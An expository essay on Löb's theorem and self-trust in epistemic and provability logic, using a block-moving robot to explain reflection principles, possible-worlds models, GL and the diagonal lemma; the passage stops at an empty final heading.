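# Löb's theorem and self-trust: why agents that reason about their own knowledge meet the obstacle even without arithmetic

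## Beliefs, knowledge and the principles that link them to truth

Löb's theorem limits what a system of reasoning can establish about its own reliability. Martin Löb proved it for formal arithmetic, but a similar limit applies to any agent that draws conclusions by rule, can describe its own beliefs and meets a few further conditions. Most of the terms used to state those conditions come from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief.

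*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander 2003) uses a robot that moves blocks around a floor as its running example. The robot stores two sentences, one saying that the dotted block is on the black block and the other that if one thing is on another, then the second is not on the first. Using its rules of inference, it derives from these that the black block is not on the dotted one, which nobody has told it. It can go on deriving things for as long as it runs. Suppose the robot now reasons about its own workings and asks whether everything it will ever conclude is true.

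An agent that has sentences only about blocks cannot ask whether its own rules of reasoning are reliable. To ask that, it needs sentences about its own conclusions. If it answers "yes", that answer is another conclusion, which it has to reach by the same rules whose reliability was in doubt.

### Theories, proofs and two ways to go wrong

Logicians call the robot's stock of sentences a theory and its starting sentences axioms. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a rule, and its last line is a theorem. The main rule, modus ponens, lets us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ"). The Greek letters stand for any sentences, and ¬φ means "not φ". Bolander distinguishes what an agent holds explicitly, as an axiom, from what it holds implicitly, as a theorem it could derive. The results about self-trust concern the implicit kind, since the robot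 asked about everything it will *ever* conclude.

A theory is inconsistent if it proves both φ and ¬φ for some sentence φ. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so an inconsistent robot can conclude anything about where the blocks are, which makes its conclusions useless for planning. A theory is unsound if any of its theorems is false. A sound theory must be consistent, because φ and ¬φ are never both true. A consistent theory can still be unsound, as when a robot with a faulty camera has consistent beliefs but is wrong about the white block. One can look for a contradiction by inspecting proofs alone, but soundness depends on how the sentences compare with the world. The robot's question was about soundness, which is the stronger requirement.

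### A symbol for belief and the principles that govern it

The simplest way to let the robot talk about its beliefs is to add a belief operator, □, which goes in front of a sentence just as "not" does. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, read such an operator as "the agent knows (or believes)" and usually let the context settle which. Since □φ is itself a sentence, □ can also apply to sentences that already contain it. If someone puts a striped block on the floor and the robot has no information about it, the robot should ask where the block is. To do that, it has to recognize its own ignorance, as in □¬□(the striped block is on the white block). The order of □ and ¬ matters, because "□φ or ¬□φ" is always true, while "□φ or □¬φ" is false whenever the agent has no view about φ.

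The robot also needs principles for reasoning with the symbol. Bolander gives his robot the axioms □(the dotted block is on the black block) and □(if one thing is on another, the second is not on the first), and points out that ordinary logic does not yield □(the black block is not on the dotted block). No principle yet connects one boxed sentence with another; the standard ones are five axioms and a rule.

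| Principle | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution (axiom K) | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | Ann believes that the shop is shut if it is Sunday, and that it is Sunday, so she believes that the shop is shut. |
| Factivity (axiom T) | □φ → φ | Ann knows that the shop is shut, so it is shut. |
| Belief consistency (axiom D) | □φ → ¬□¬φ | Ann believes that the shop is shut, so she does not also believe that it is not. |
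| Positive introspection (axiom 4) | □φ → □□φ | Ann believes that the shop is shut, so she believes that she believes it. |
| Negative introspection (axiom 5) | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | Ann does not believe that the shop is shut, so she believes that she does not believe it. |
| Necessitation (a rule) | if φ is a theorem, so is □φ | "It is Sunday or it is not" is a theorem, so "Ann believes that it is Sunday or it is not" is one too. |

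Necessitation applies only to theorems, the sentences one can prove without any special information. It therefore does not imply φ → □φ, which would make Ann believe every truth about the shop.

Necessitation and distribution together make the agent believe every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no person does. Bolander considers this "logical omniscience" a serious fault in a model of explicit belief but tolerable in a model of implicit belief.

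Factivity, □φ → φ, is the only principle in the table that relates beliefs to the facts. The others relate beliefs to other beliefs or to theorems. A statement that links belief to truth in this way is called a reflection principle, and factivity is the basic case. (Bolander uses the term more widely, for nearly everything in the table.) Hardly anyone disputes factivity for knowledge, since nobody can know that a shop is shut when it is open. It is plainly false as a general description of belief, because people can believe things that are false, and so can robots with faulty cameras.

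### Possible worlds

Jaakko Hintikka's philosophical work is the source of a common picture of belief and knowledge, in which an agent cannot tell which of several situations it is in and believes whatever holds in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who wonders whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog, which makes four possible worlds. In the actual world there is a hen and no dog. Zoe cannot see the yard, but the hen never stops clucking and the dog, if there is one, never barks. The two worlds that fit what she hears, one with only a hen and one with a hen and a dog, are the worlds accessible from the actual one.

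A model consists of worlds, an accessibility relation (which worlds the agent considers possible from which) and the basic facts at each world. The formula □φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world accessible from it. So Zoe knows that there is a hen, because both accessible worlds contain one. She does not know that there is a dog, because one of them has none. She also knows that she does not know this. The same two worlds are accessible from each of them, so in both worlds she does not know that there is a dog.

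Distribution holds in every such model, because if φ → ψ and φ are both true at all accessible worlds, so is ψ. Necessitation preserves validity, because a sentence that is true at every world of every model is true at all accessible worlds. Each of the other axioms corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation. All instances of the axiom hold under every assignment of basic facts to worlds exactly when the relation meets that condition.

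Factivity requires the accessibility relation to be *reflexive*, meaning that every world is accessible from itself. Whatever holds at all accessible worlds then holds at the agent's own world. If some world is not accessible from itself, φ can be false there and true at every other world, in which case an agent in that world believes a falsehood.

Belief consistency requires the accessibility relation to be *serial*, meaning that every world has at least one world accessible from it. If a world has none, every sentence, even a contradiction, is trivially true at all worlds accessible from it, so the agent there believes everything.

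Positive introspection corresponds to a *transitive* accessibility relation, meaning that if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w. Every world two steps from w is therefore also one step from w. So if φ holds at every world one step away, it also holds at every world two steps away, as □□φ requires.

Negative introspection requires the relation to be *Euclidean*, meaning that if u and v are both accessible from w, then u is accessible from v. Suppose the agent at w does not believe φ. Then φ is false at some world u accessible from w. Since u is also accessible from every world v that the agent considers possible at w, the agent does not believe φ at any of those worlds. At w, it therefore believes that it does not believe φ.

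The standard logics all include distribution, modus ponens and necessitation, but differ in which other principles they add. S4 adds factivity and positive introspection. S5 adds factivity and negative introspection, which together imply positive introspection. KD45 adds belief consistency and both kinds of introspection, but not factivity. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) describes S5 as the standard logic of knowledge and KD45 as the standard logic of belief. Hintikka accepted only S4 for knowledge, understandably, since negative introspection can fail. Someone who mistakenly thinks she knows that the shop is shut does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.

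KD45 allows false beliefs. In a variant of Zoe's story, the yard is empty and the clucking comes from a recording. From the empty-yard world the only accessible world is one with a hen, and from that world the only accessible world is itself. This relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, but not reflexive. Zoe wrongly believes that there is a hen, but at the one world she considers possible, everything she believes is true. So for every φ she believes that □φ → φ, even when φ is the false statement "there is a hen".

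The example generalizes. In a Euclidean relation every accessible world is accessible from itself (let u and v in the definition be the same world), so □(□φ → φ) is a theorem of KD45 for every φ. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) contains the more general result that φ is a theorem of S5 exactly when □φ is a theorem of KD45. An agent of the standard kind therefore takes its beliefs to be knowledge. General self-trust is not listed as an axiom of KD45, but it follows from the axioms. The models show that no contradiction results as long as the language contains only what they interpret, which excludes self-referential sentences.

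### Reasoners that believe and systems that prove

So far □ has meant belief or knowledge, but it can equally mean "the system proves". The logician Raymond Smullyan built much of his popular work on switching between these readings. In a 1986 paper, which Ahrenbach quotes, he described a "complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. Smullyan (1987) develops this parallel in detail in *Forever Undecided*, where he writes Bp for "the reasoner believes p" and sorts reasoners by how much they believe about themselves.

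A reasoner of type 1 believes every tautology (every sentence true by its propositional form alone, such as "p or not p") and whatever follows from his beliefs by modus ponens. Smullyan admits that this takes "something like immortality", as there are infinitely many tautologies. A reasoner of type 2 also believes that his beliefs are closed under modus ponens, which amounts to believing every instance of distribution. A reasoner of type 3 also believes Bp (that he believes p) whenever he believes p, which is necessitation in the reasoner's own terms. A reasoner of type 4 also believes that he works this way, which means he believes every instance of Bp → BBp, or positive introspection. The sequence ends there because a reasoner of type 4 already knows that he is of type 4. Each such reasoner can prove about himself whatever an outsider can prove about all of them by propositional logic.

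If "proves" replaces "believes" throughout, these become definitions of types of formal system. B was Gödel's abbreviation for *beweisbar*, German for "provable". Peano arithmetic, the usual formal theory of the whole numbers, is a system of type 4. An argument that relies only on the listed conditions does not depend on what B means, so it applies to both believers and formal systems. The parallel gives no reason to think that a given person or machine meets the conditions, so that has to be checked case by case.

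When a system adopts factivity, □φ → φ, as an axiom about its own proofs, the formula means "if this system proves φ, then φ". Ahrenbach accordingly compares a logic of knowledge that contains factivity with a mathematical system that asserts its own soundness. It therefore matters who asserts the formula. Bolander distinguishes an external view, in which a theory is our description of an agent, from an internal view, in which the theory is the agent's own means of reasoning. We can describe a thermostat externally as knowing that the room is cold, though it contains no sentences. On the external view, □φ → φ means that the agent is accurate. On the internal view, the agent itself holds that it is accurate, which is self-trust. A puzzle in *Forever Undecided* depends on this difference. The reader can safely use the fact that a certain reasoner is always accurate, but a paradox would follow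 if the reasoner could use it too.

### Three strengths of self-trust

An agent can trust itself about a single sentence. The robot may accept "if I believe that the white block is on the floor, then it is" without committing itself to anything about its other beliefs. Some such instances add nothing new, because an agent that already believes φ can derive "if I believe φ, then φ" by propositional logic. Others are stronger, such as □⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction. This instance is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "I do not believe a contradiction", so an agent that accepts it believes in its own consistency. Löb's theorem is about which single instances an agent can accept while remaining consistent.

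An agent may instead accept □φ → φ for every φ. This is a schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains is a pattern that yields a sentence each time a particular formula replaces φ. The schema is not itself a sentence of the language, so an agent that accepts it accepts infinitely many sentences, though any one proof uses only finitely many of them. A schema can also be limited to a restricted set of sentences, as Bolander often does. For example, the set might include every sentence about blocks and exclude every sentence about beliefs.

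The strongest form of the principle linking belief to truth is the single sentence "everything I believe is true". The operator □ cannot express it because □ attaches to sentences. If x ranges over objects, "for every x, if □x …" is as ungrammatical as "for every x, if not x …". To generalise about beliefs, the agent needs a belief predicate K, which applies to names of sentences. In K(⌜φ⌝), the corner quotes form a name for the sentence φ. (This K is unrelated to axiom K.) A predicate accepts a variable in place of a name, so the agent can write ∀x(K(x) → True(x)), which means "for every sentence x, if I believe x, then x is true".

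Bolander prefers predicates largely because of what they can express in this way. His examples include "Bill knows everything Sue knows" and an agent's belief that some of its own beliefs are false, which is the exact denial of the strongest form of self-trust. The drawback is that a language with names for its own sentences may also contain sentences that refer to themselves.

The strongest form, a single sentence stating that all the agent's beliefs are true, needs the predicate "True", unlike the other two. If the agent accepts True(⌜φ⌝) → φ for each φ, this general sentence implies every instance of the schema. The instances do not in general imply the general sentence, because a proof can use only finitely many of them. An agent could therefore accept every instance and still be unable to conclude that all its beliefs are true.

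Writers can easily shift from one form to another. In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan calls a reasoner "conceited" if, for every proposition p, he believes that if he ever believes p, then p must be true. This is the schema. In the next sentence, Smullyan says the same reasoner believes he is incapable of believing any false proposition, which is the general sentence. The shift causes no problem in the book because its proofs about conceited reasoners use only particular instances of Bp → p.

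## Löb's theorem as a result about any reasoner

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin sent a question to the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* about a sentence η that expresses its own provability, so that η ↔ □η is a theorem. He asked whether η is provable or whether the system can neither prove nor refute it. Gödel had based his incompleteness theorems on a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is itself unprovable, and that sentence has to be unprovable if the system is consistent. There is no obvious answer for Henkin's sentence, because it is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and both seem possible.

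*The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) describes what followed. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses for "provable". He accepted any formula that the system can prove of exactly the provable sentences. One example, suggested by Henkin, is "x is provable and x is not s", where s is the sentence one gets by applying this formula to s. The extra clause excludes only s, which was not provable anyway, so the formula still meets Kreisel's condition. In this contrived sense s expresses its own provability, but the system can refute it, because it amounts to "s is provable and s is not s". A similar trick produces a sentence that expresses its own provability and is provable. Henkin objected in a review that such a formula expresses "a different proposition even though it has the same extension".

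Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, settled the question for every provability formula that meets certain conditions: Henkin's sentence is provable. Löb's first draft dealt with that sentence alone, and the journal's referee pointed out that the method proved something more general. (Visser later asked Henkin whether he had been the referee, and he had.) The general result is Löb's theorem:

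If □φ → φ is a theorem, then φ is a theorem.

Henkin's sentence is a special case, because η ↔ □η includes □η → η. Löb listed five conditions, but Halbach and Visser note that the proof needs only necessitation, distribution and positive introspection. Logicians call these three the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions, because David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had stated more complicated versions in a 1939 textbook. The contrived formula with the extra clause fails distribution.

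### The proof

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out the proof in twelve lines. The proof doesn't depend on what □ means, so we can read it as "the agent believes". The proof assumes that □φ → φ is a theorem for a particular sentence φ, and that φ has a Löb sentence ψ, meaning one equivalent to "if the agent believes ψ, then φ".

| Line | Theorem | Justification |
|---|---|---|
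| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Fixed point |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Necessitation, line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Distribution, line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribution, line 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | Positive introspection |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | Self-trust about φ, the assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | Necessitation, line 10 |
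| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Suppose the robot accepts "if I believe that the white block is on the floor, then it is". Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if I believe ψ, then the white block is on the floor". The robot could reason as follows. "Suppose I believe ψ. Then I believe that if I believe ψ, the block is on the floor. I also believe that I believe ψ. So I believe that the block is on the floor, and since I trust myself about that, it is. I have shown that if I believe ψ, the block is on the floor. This is equivalent to ψ, so I have proved ψ. So I believe ψ, and therefore the block is on the floor."

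The robot has not looked at the block. If it also trusts itself about "the white block is not on the floor", the same reasoning leads it to conclude that too. So two instances of self-trust are enough to make it inconsistent, and an agent that accepts the whole schema can derive every sentence.

The proof uses self-trust only at line 8. The first seven lines hold for any φ, even a false one, so a reasoner that believes a Löb sentence for φ always believes φ too.

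None of the proof's twelve lines mentions a number. We use arithmetic only before the proof starts, to get the fixed point and to check that a given proof predicate meets the conditions. The fixed point comes from the diagonal lemma, which applies to languages that can name and substitute their own expressions. The textbook explains how to check the conditions for Peano arithmetic. Necessitation holds because a proof is a finite object with a code number, and Peano arithmetic can prove by calculation that the number codes a proof. For distribution, we join a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and add χ as the last line. Positive introspection is much harder, because Peano arithmetic itself has to prove that necessitation holds, which takes about a dozen pages. For an agent described in epistemic logic, we don't prove the conditions but assume them when we choose the axioms.

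Predicates other than provability also meet the conditions. Halbach and Visser point out that "x = x", which is true of every sentence, meets all of them. This predicate describes an agent that believes everything. Löb's theorem holds trivially for that agent because □φ is always a theorem, so φ follows from □φ → φ in one step.

The theorem covers what an agent can *prove* about its beliefs, but an agent that meets the conditions can also carry out the reasoning about itself. The result is Löb's axiom:

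□(□φ → φ) → □φ

Under the axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ, an agent that believes its belief in φ would be correct also believes φ. To derive the axiom, we call the whole formula χ and assume □χ and □(□φ → φ). Positive introspection gives □□(□φ → φ). By distribution, this and □χ give □□φ. Applying distribution again, to □□φ and □(□φ → φ), gives □φ. So □χ → χ is a theorem, and by Löb's theorem χ is too.

### Consistency as a special case

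Let φ be the contradiction ⊥. Self-trust about ⊥ is then the belief that one is consistent, ¬□⊥. If an agent that meets the conditions can prove its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove ⊥. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that it is consistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The Löb sentence ψ here satisfies ψ ↔ (□ψ → ⊥), which is the same as ψ ↔ ¬□ψ, so ψ is Gödel's sentence.

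Gödel noticed the connection with self-trust as early as 1933. In a remark quoted by Halbach and Visser, he observes that □(□φ → φ) cannot hold generally when □ means provability in a system containing arithmetic. If it did, the system would prove the instance in which φ is a false equation, and would therefore prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows that □φ → φ is unprovable for every sentence φ that the system does not already prove, not only for false equations.

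A system's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. According to the textbook, Gödel's result matters because it undermines Hilbert's hope of proving strong theories consistent using much weaker ones. If a strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, a weaker theory cannot prove it either.

An agent convinced of its own consistency can add ¬□⊥ to its axioms, as long as □ still refers to proofs from the old axioms. The enlarged system can then prove that the old system is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. The textbook illustrates this with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Adding the consistency statement for ZFC gives ZFC⁺, and adding the one for ZFC⁺ gives ZFC⁺⁺. One can combine the infinitely many theories produced this way and keep extending the result, but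 Gödel's theorem applies again at each step. If □ instead refers to proofs from all the axioms, including the new one, the enlarged system is inconsistent.

### The resemblance to Curry's paradox

Löb's paper also contains a paradox in ordinary language, which he credits to the referee. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A can be anything. Suppose B is true. Then, as B states, if B is true, so is A. Since we supposed that B is true, A is true. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true. Logicians call this Curry's paradox, and the textbook uses it to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb remarks that the argument never uses the word "not". It can therefore be used to test systems that have no symbol for negation, where one cannot look for a contradiction of the usual form.

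Löb's proof has the same outline as Curry's argument, with belief in place of truth. Curry's argument moves in both directions between "B is true" and B. An agent cannot move from □ψ to ψ, because it may believe something false. The proof avoids that step by working out the consequences of ψ inside the agent's beliefs, where □ψ leads to □(□ψ → φ) and then to □φ. It moves from belief to fact only at the end, and only for φ, the one sentence for which we assumed self-trust.

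Curry's argument is a paradox because it moves from "B is true" to B, a step everyone accepts, so the reasoner seems to have no premise to give up. Löb's argument instead assumes □φ → φ, which the reasoner can give up, so the result is a theorem rather than a paradox. If a predicate satisfies True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every φ, as truth should, then it meets all of Löb's conditions and also implies self-trust, True(⌜φ⌝) → φ, for every φ. No consistent theory with the required fixed points can therefore contain such a predicate.

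### Removing one assumption at a time

A proof shows that its assumptions are sufficient. To find out whether each one is also necessary, we can drop it, keep the others, and look for a consistent agent that accepts "if I believe p, then p is true" for some sentence p without believing p.

Löb's axiom can fail when there is no Löb sentence. One example is a model with a single world that is accessible from itself and where p is false. There □p is false, so □p → p is true. This makes □(□p → p) true while □p is false, so Löb's axiom fails. In this model □χ always has the same truth value as χ, so distribution, factivity and both kinds of introspection hold for every sentence, and necessitation preserves truth. But the model cannot contain a Löb sentence for p, which would be a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → p. That equivalence would reduce to ψ ↔ (ψ → p) and, because p is false, to ψ ↔ ¬ψ. General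 self-trust is harmless in S5 and KD45 because they lack such sentences.

An agent without positive introspection can have a Löb sentence and accept its own consistency without deriving a contradiction. To see this, number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and let only world n + 1 be accessible from world n. Then □χ is true at a world exactly when χ is true at the next one. Every world has an accessible world, so belief consistency holds and □⊥ → ⊥ is true everywhere. A Löb sentence ψ for a φ that is false at every world has to satisfy ψ ↔ ¬□ψ, so ψ must be true at a world exactly when it is false at the next. This holds if ψ is true at the even-numbered worlds and false at the odd ones. Distribution and necessitation also hold, as in any possible-worlds model.

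The proof fails at line 6. At world 1 the agent believes ψ, because ψ is true at world 2. But at world 2 the agent does not believe ψ, because ψ is false at world 3. So at world 1 it believes ψ and also believes that it does not believe ψ, which is odd but not contradictory. The chain also allows other self-referential sentences. For example, the truth values for ψ ↔ ¬□□ψ can repeat in the pattern true, true, false, false.

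Without positive introspection, the agent can keep its belief in its own consistency, but it still cannot have general self-trust. At world 1, □ψ is true and ψ is false, so factivity fails for ψ. Choosing another model would not restore general self-trust, because Richard Montague proved that factivity for all sentences, necessitation and a suitable fixed point together lead to a contradiction, even without positive introspection.

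Arithmetic, which has a fixed point for every formula, gives the same result, so the chain does not depend on our putting in a few self-referential sentences by hand. J. Barkley Rosser, improving on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, introduced an unusual way of expressing provability. A Rosser predicate applies to φ if there is a proof of φ and no proof of ¬φ with an equal or smaller code number. In a consistent theory the second condition never excludes anything, so the predicate applies to exactly the theorems. But because the condition is part of the definition, Peano arithmetic can prove that no contradiction is provable in this sense. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) concludes from this that no Rosser predicate satisfies both distribution and positive introspection.

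Which of the two fails depends on the order in which proofs are listed. Kurahashi (2018), in *Rosser provability and normal modal logics*, constructed a Rosser predicate that satisfies exactly the laws of KD, the logic of necessitation, distribution and belief consistency. He changed the list of proofs so that it follows the ordinary one unless an inconsistency turns up, and would then switch to printing every formula, in an order chosen to imitate models in which each world has an accessible world. For a consistent theory the switch never happens, but the theory cannot prove this. Kurahashi's predicate and the ordinary one therefore apply to the same sentences and differ only in what the theory can prove about each predicate. Here the agent has full arithmetic, with all its fixed points, and can still prove its own consistency because positive introspection fails.

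Arai found Rosser predicates that keep positive introspection but lose distribution. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) later narrowed down which use of distribution matters. It reports a Rosser predicate that satisfies positive introspection and a condition weaker than distribution, under which □χ → □θ is a theorem whenever χ → θ is. This condition is enough for line 4 of Löb's proof, where the agent draws a consequence from a single belief, but not for line 5, where the agent must combine its belief that □ψ → φ with its belief that □ψ. An agent that does not always combine two beliefs can therefore escape the theorem, but failing to combine them is a serious handicap in a planner.

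A trivial example shows that the proof depends on necessitation, the rule that the agent believes what it has proved. Suppose an agent believes nothing, so that □χ is false for every χ. Distribution, positive introspection and factivity are all true, since each is a conditional whose first part is false. A Löb sentence also exists, because any true sentence will serve. We can therefore say without contradiction that this agent could never have a false belief, whatever the subject.

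### Löb's axiom in possible worlds

Löb's axiom, like factivity and the other principles of belief, corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the relation must be transitive, and there must be no infinite sequence of worlds each accessible from the one before. This rules out loops, since going round a loop forever produces such a sequence.

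Suppose the relation meets this condition and □φ is false at some world w. Then φ is false at some world accessible from w. If φ is also false at some world accessible from that one, we move there, and we repeat this for as long as we can. Since no path is endless, we reach a world u where φ is false, although it is true at every world accessible from u. So □φ is true at u, and □φ → φ, which expresses self-trust about φ, is false there. By transitivity u is accessible from w, so the agent at w does not believe □φ → φ. Therefore, if the agent does believe □φ → φ, it believes φ, which is Löb's axiom.

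If there is an endless path, we can refute the axiom by making φ false at the worlds on the path and true at all others. At each world on the path, □φ is false because φ is false at the next world, which is accessible. So □φ → φ is true at every world in the model, and the agent at the start of the path believes it without believing φ. The single reflexive world and the infinite chain both contain such a path.

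Transitivity is the condition for positive introspection, so Löb's axiom should imply that principle. Dick de Jongh found a short derivation. Suppose the agent believes φ. Then it also believes that if it believes "φ and □φ", then φ and □φ both hold, because it already believes φ, and believing the conjunction includes believing φ. Löb's axiom, applied to the conjunction, then implies that the agent believes "φ and □φ", and therefore believes □φ.

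Löb's axiom conflicts with both factivity and belief consistency. Factivity requires every world to be accessible from itself, which creates a loop. Belief consistency requires every world to have an accessible world, which creates an endless path. Under Löb's axiom, every path must end at a world from which no world is accessible, and the agent at such a world believes everything, including ⊥. We can also derive the conflict from the axioms. Either principle yields □⊥ → ⊥, necessitation gives □(□⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's axiom gives □⊥, from which ⊥ follows. Ahrenbach uses this argument to conclude that KD45 and S5 both become contradictory once the language contains Löb sentences. Adding negative introspection to Löb's axiom makes □⊥ a theorem, so the agent believes everything.

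The logic with distribution, necessitation and Löb's axiom is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. It includes neither factivity nor belief consistency. The Alignment Forum entry *Provability logic* gives a quick proof that GL is consistent. If □χ is interpreted as true for every χ, all the axioms are true while ⊥ remains false. This interpretation also makes ¬□⊥ false, so GL cannot prove it.

Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that GL proves every formula that holds in all models with a transitive relation and no endless path. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every sentence obtained by reading □ as "Peano arithmetic proves" and replacing the letters with arithmetical sentences. So Löb's axiom and the basic rules for □ are enough to derive everything Peano arithmetic can prove about its own proofs that this simple language can express.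 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom first appeared as a principle about □ in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not discuss arithmetic.

GL also has fixed points. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that if p occurs in a formula F(p) only inside the scope of □, then F has a fixed point in GL that does not contain p, and any two such fixed points are provably equivalent. The fixed point of ¬□p is ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement of consistency. The fixed point of □p → φ is □φ → φ, because in GL believing □φ → φ is equivalent to believing φ. A Löb sentence for φ is therefore provably equivalent to the agent's self-trust about φ. An agent whose beliefs obey GL meets the Löbian obstacle even if its language has no way to quote a sentence.

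### Modest reasoners

Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if he believes □φ → φ only when he believes φ. Löb's theorem implies that every reasoner of type 4 who has the necessary Löb sentences is modest. A conceited reasoner believes □φ → φ for every φ, so if he is of type 4 and has those sentences, he believes everything.

Modesty in this sense does not require caution about one's own fallibility. Peano arithmetic proves only truths about the whole numbers, so every instance of □φ → φ is true of it, but it still cannot prove "if Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". A modest reasoner can also be wrong about himself. If we add to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the resulting system is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but it can prove its own inconsistency.

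In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if he avoids that error, so that he believes φ whenever he believes that he believes φ. Peano arithmetic is stable, since if it proves that φ is provable, then φ is provable. Stability is a weaker kind of reliability than accuracy because it relates beliefs only to other beliefs. Yet a consistent, stable reasoner who meets Löb's conditions cannot believe that he is stable. To believe this, he would have to accept □□φ → □φ for every φ. That is self-trust about the sentence □φ, so by Löb's theorem he would believe □φ. Since he is stable, he would then believe φ. This holds for every φ, so he would be inconsistent.

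Modesty does not limit how an agent uses beliefs it already holds. A robot that has concluded that the white block is on the floor can use that conclusion in its plans without assuming that its conclusions are reliable. It would need that assumption to rely on a conclusion it has not yet reached, for instance when it must decide now whether to act later on whatever it or a successor has proved by then.

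## How diagonalisation works and which results need it

Löb's proof starts from a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if the agent believes ψ, then φ". In English we could write ψ using the words "this sentence". Formal languages usually have no such expression, and the designer of a robot has little reason to add one. But any language that can describe its own expressions well enough still contains a sentence like ψ. Logicians call the method for finding it diagonalisation.

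### A phrase and its own quotation

The philosopher W. V. Quine showed how to do without "this". Quotation marks turn a phrase into a name for that phrase, so we can write a phrase after its own quotation and get a sentence about the phrase. For example, "has just four words" has just four words. That is true, but it is only about the four quoted words. To get a sentence about the whole of itself, we need a phrase that mentions the operation we have just carried out:

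> "appended to its own quotation is a sentence the robot does not believe" appended to its own quotation is a sentence the robot does not believe.

The subject is the phrase in quotation marks. The rest is about the sentence we get by writing that phrase after its own quotation, which is the displayed sentence itself, word for word. So the displayed sentence is true exactly when the robot does not believe it, which makes it a knower sentence. To get a Löb sentence, we change the end of the phrase, in both places, to "yields a sentence that the robot believes only if the white block is on the floor".

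No sentence can contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would be longer than the sentence. Quine's sentence instead contains a quotation of half of itself and a recipe for building the whole sentence from that half.

### The diagonal lemma

In a formal language, a phrase with a gap is a formula A(x) with a free variable x, and the corner quotes in ⌜A(x)⌝ serve as quotation marks. We substitute the formula's name for x, rather than writing a phrase after its own quotation, and get the sentence A(⌜A(x)⌝). Bailitis (2024), in *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, calls this sentence the diagonalisation of A(x). Suppose we want a sentence G that is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) for some property P.

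1. Find a formula Dg(x, y) that means "y is the diagonalisation of x".
2. Let F(x) be ∃y(Dg(x, y) ∧ P(y)), which means "the diagonalisation of x has property P".
3. Let G be the diagonalisation of F(x). So G is ∃y(Dg(⌜F(x)⌝, y) ∧ P(y)).

G means that the diagonalisation of F(x), which is G itself, has property P. To prove G ↔ P(⌜G⌝), the theory needs just the fact that ⌜G⌝ is the only y for which Dg(⌜F(x)⌝, y) holds. If G is true, some y is the diagonalisation of F(x) and has property P. This y must be ⌜G⌝, so P(⌜G⌝) is true. Conversely, if P(⌜G⌝) is true, then ⌜G⌝ is such a y, so G is true. This equivalence is the diagonal lemma, and when P(x) is K(x) → φ, it gives a Löb sentence for φ.

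The proof uses names for expressions, a way to describe substitution, and a theory that can prove what a given substitution yields. If the theory can't prove this, G and P(⌜G⌝) still have the same truth value, but the theory may be unable to prove that they do. Bailitis points out that Rudolf Carnap's 1934 version of the lemma, the first general one, was about sameness of truth value rather than provability. Löb's proof needs the equivalence to be a theorem, because necessitation applies only to theorems. An agent that can describe substitution but can't work out the results could have a Löb sentence in its language without being able to use it.

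None of these requirements involves belief. A robot that stores sentences as text and edits them already meets most of them, and P can be any property that its language can express. Banning sentences that mention themselves directly would not remove the obstacle, because a more general lemma, which Bailitis takes from a textbook by George Boolos, provides several sentences at once, each equivalent to a chosen statement about all of them. For example, sentence A can be equivalent to "the robot believes B" while sentence B is equivalent to "the robot does not believe A".

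A sentence can also refer to itself more loosely, by referring to everything. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, says that a language has "reflection" if everything in it that refers can also be referred to, and calls a sentence "universal" if it refers to everything the language can refer to. A universal sentence in a language with reflection must therefore refer to itself. His example is "All sentences are false", and an agent's belief that all its beliefs are true likewise covers itself. Such a sentence refers to itself only as one case among many, whereas Löb's proof requires a sentence equivalent to a chosen statement about itself alone. The diagonal lemma provides such a sentence for any statement we choose.

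### Strings in place of numbers

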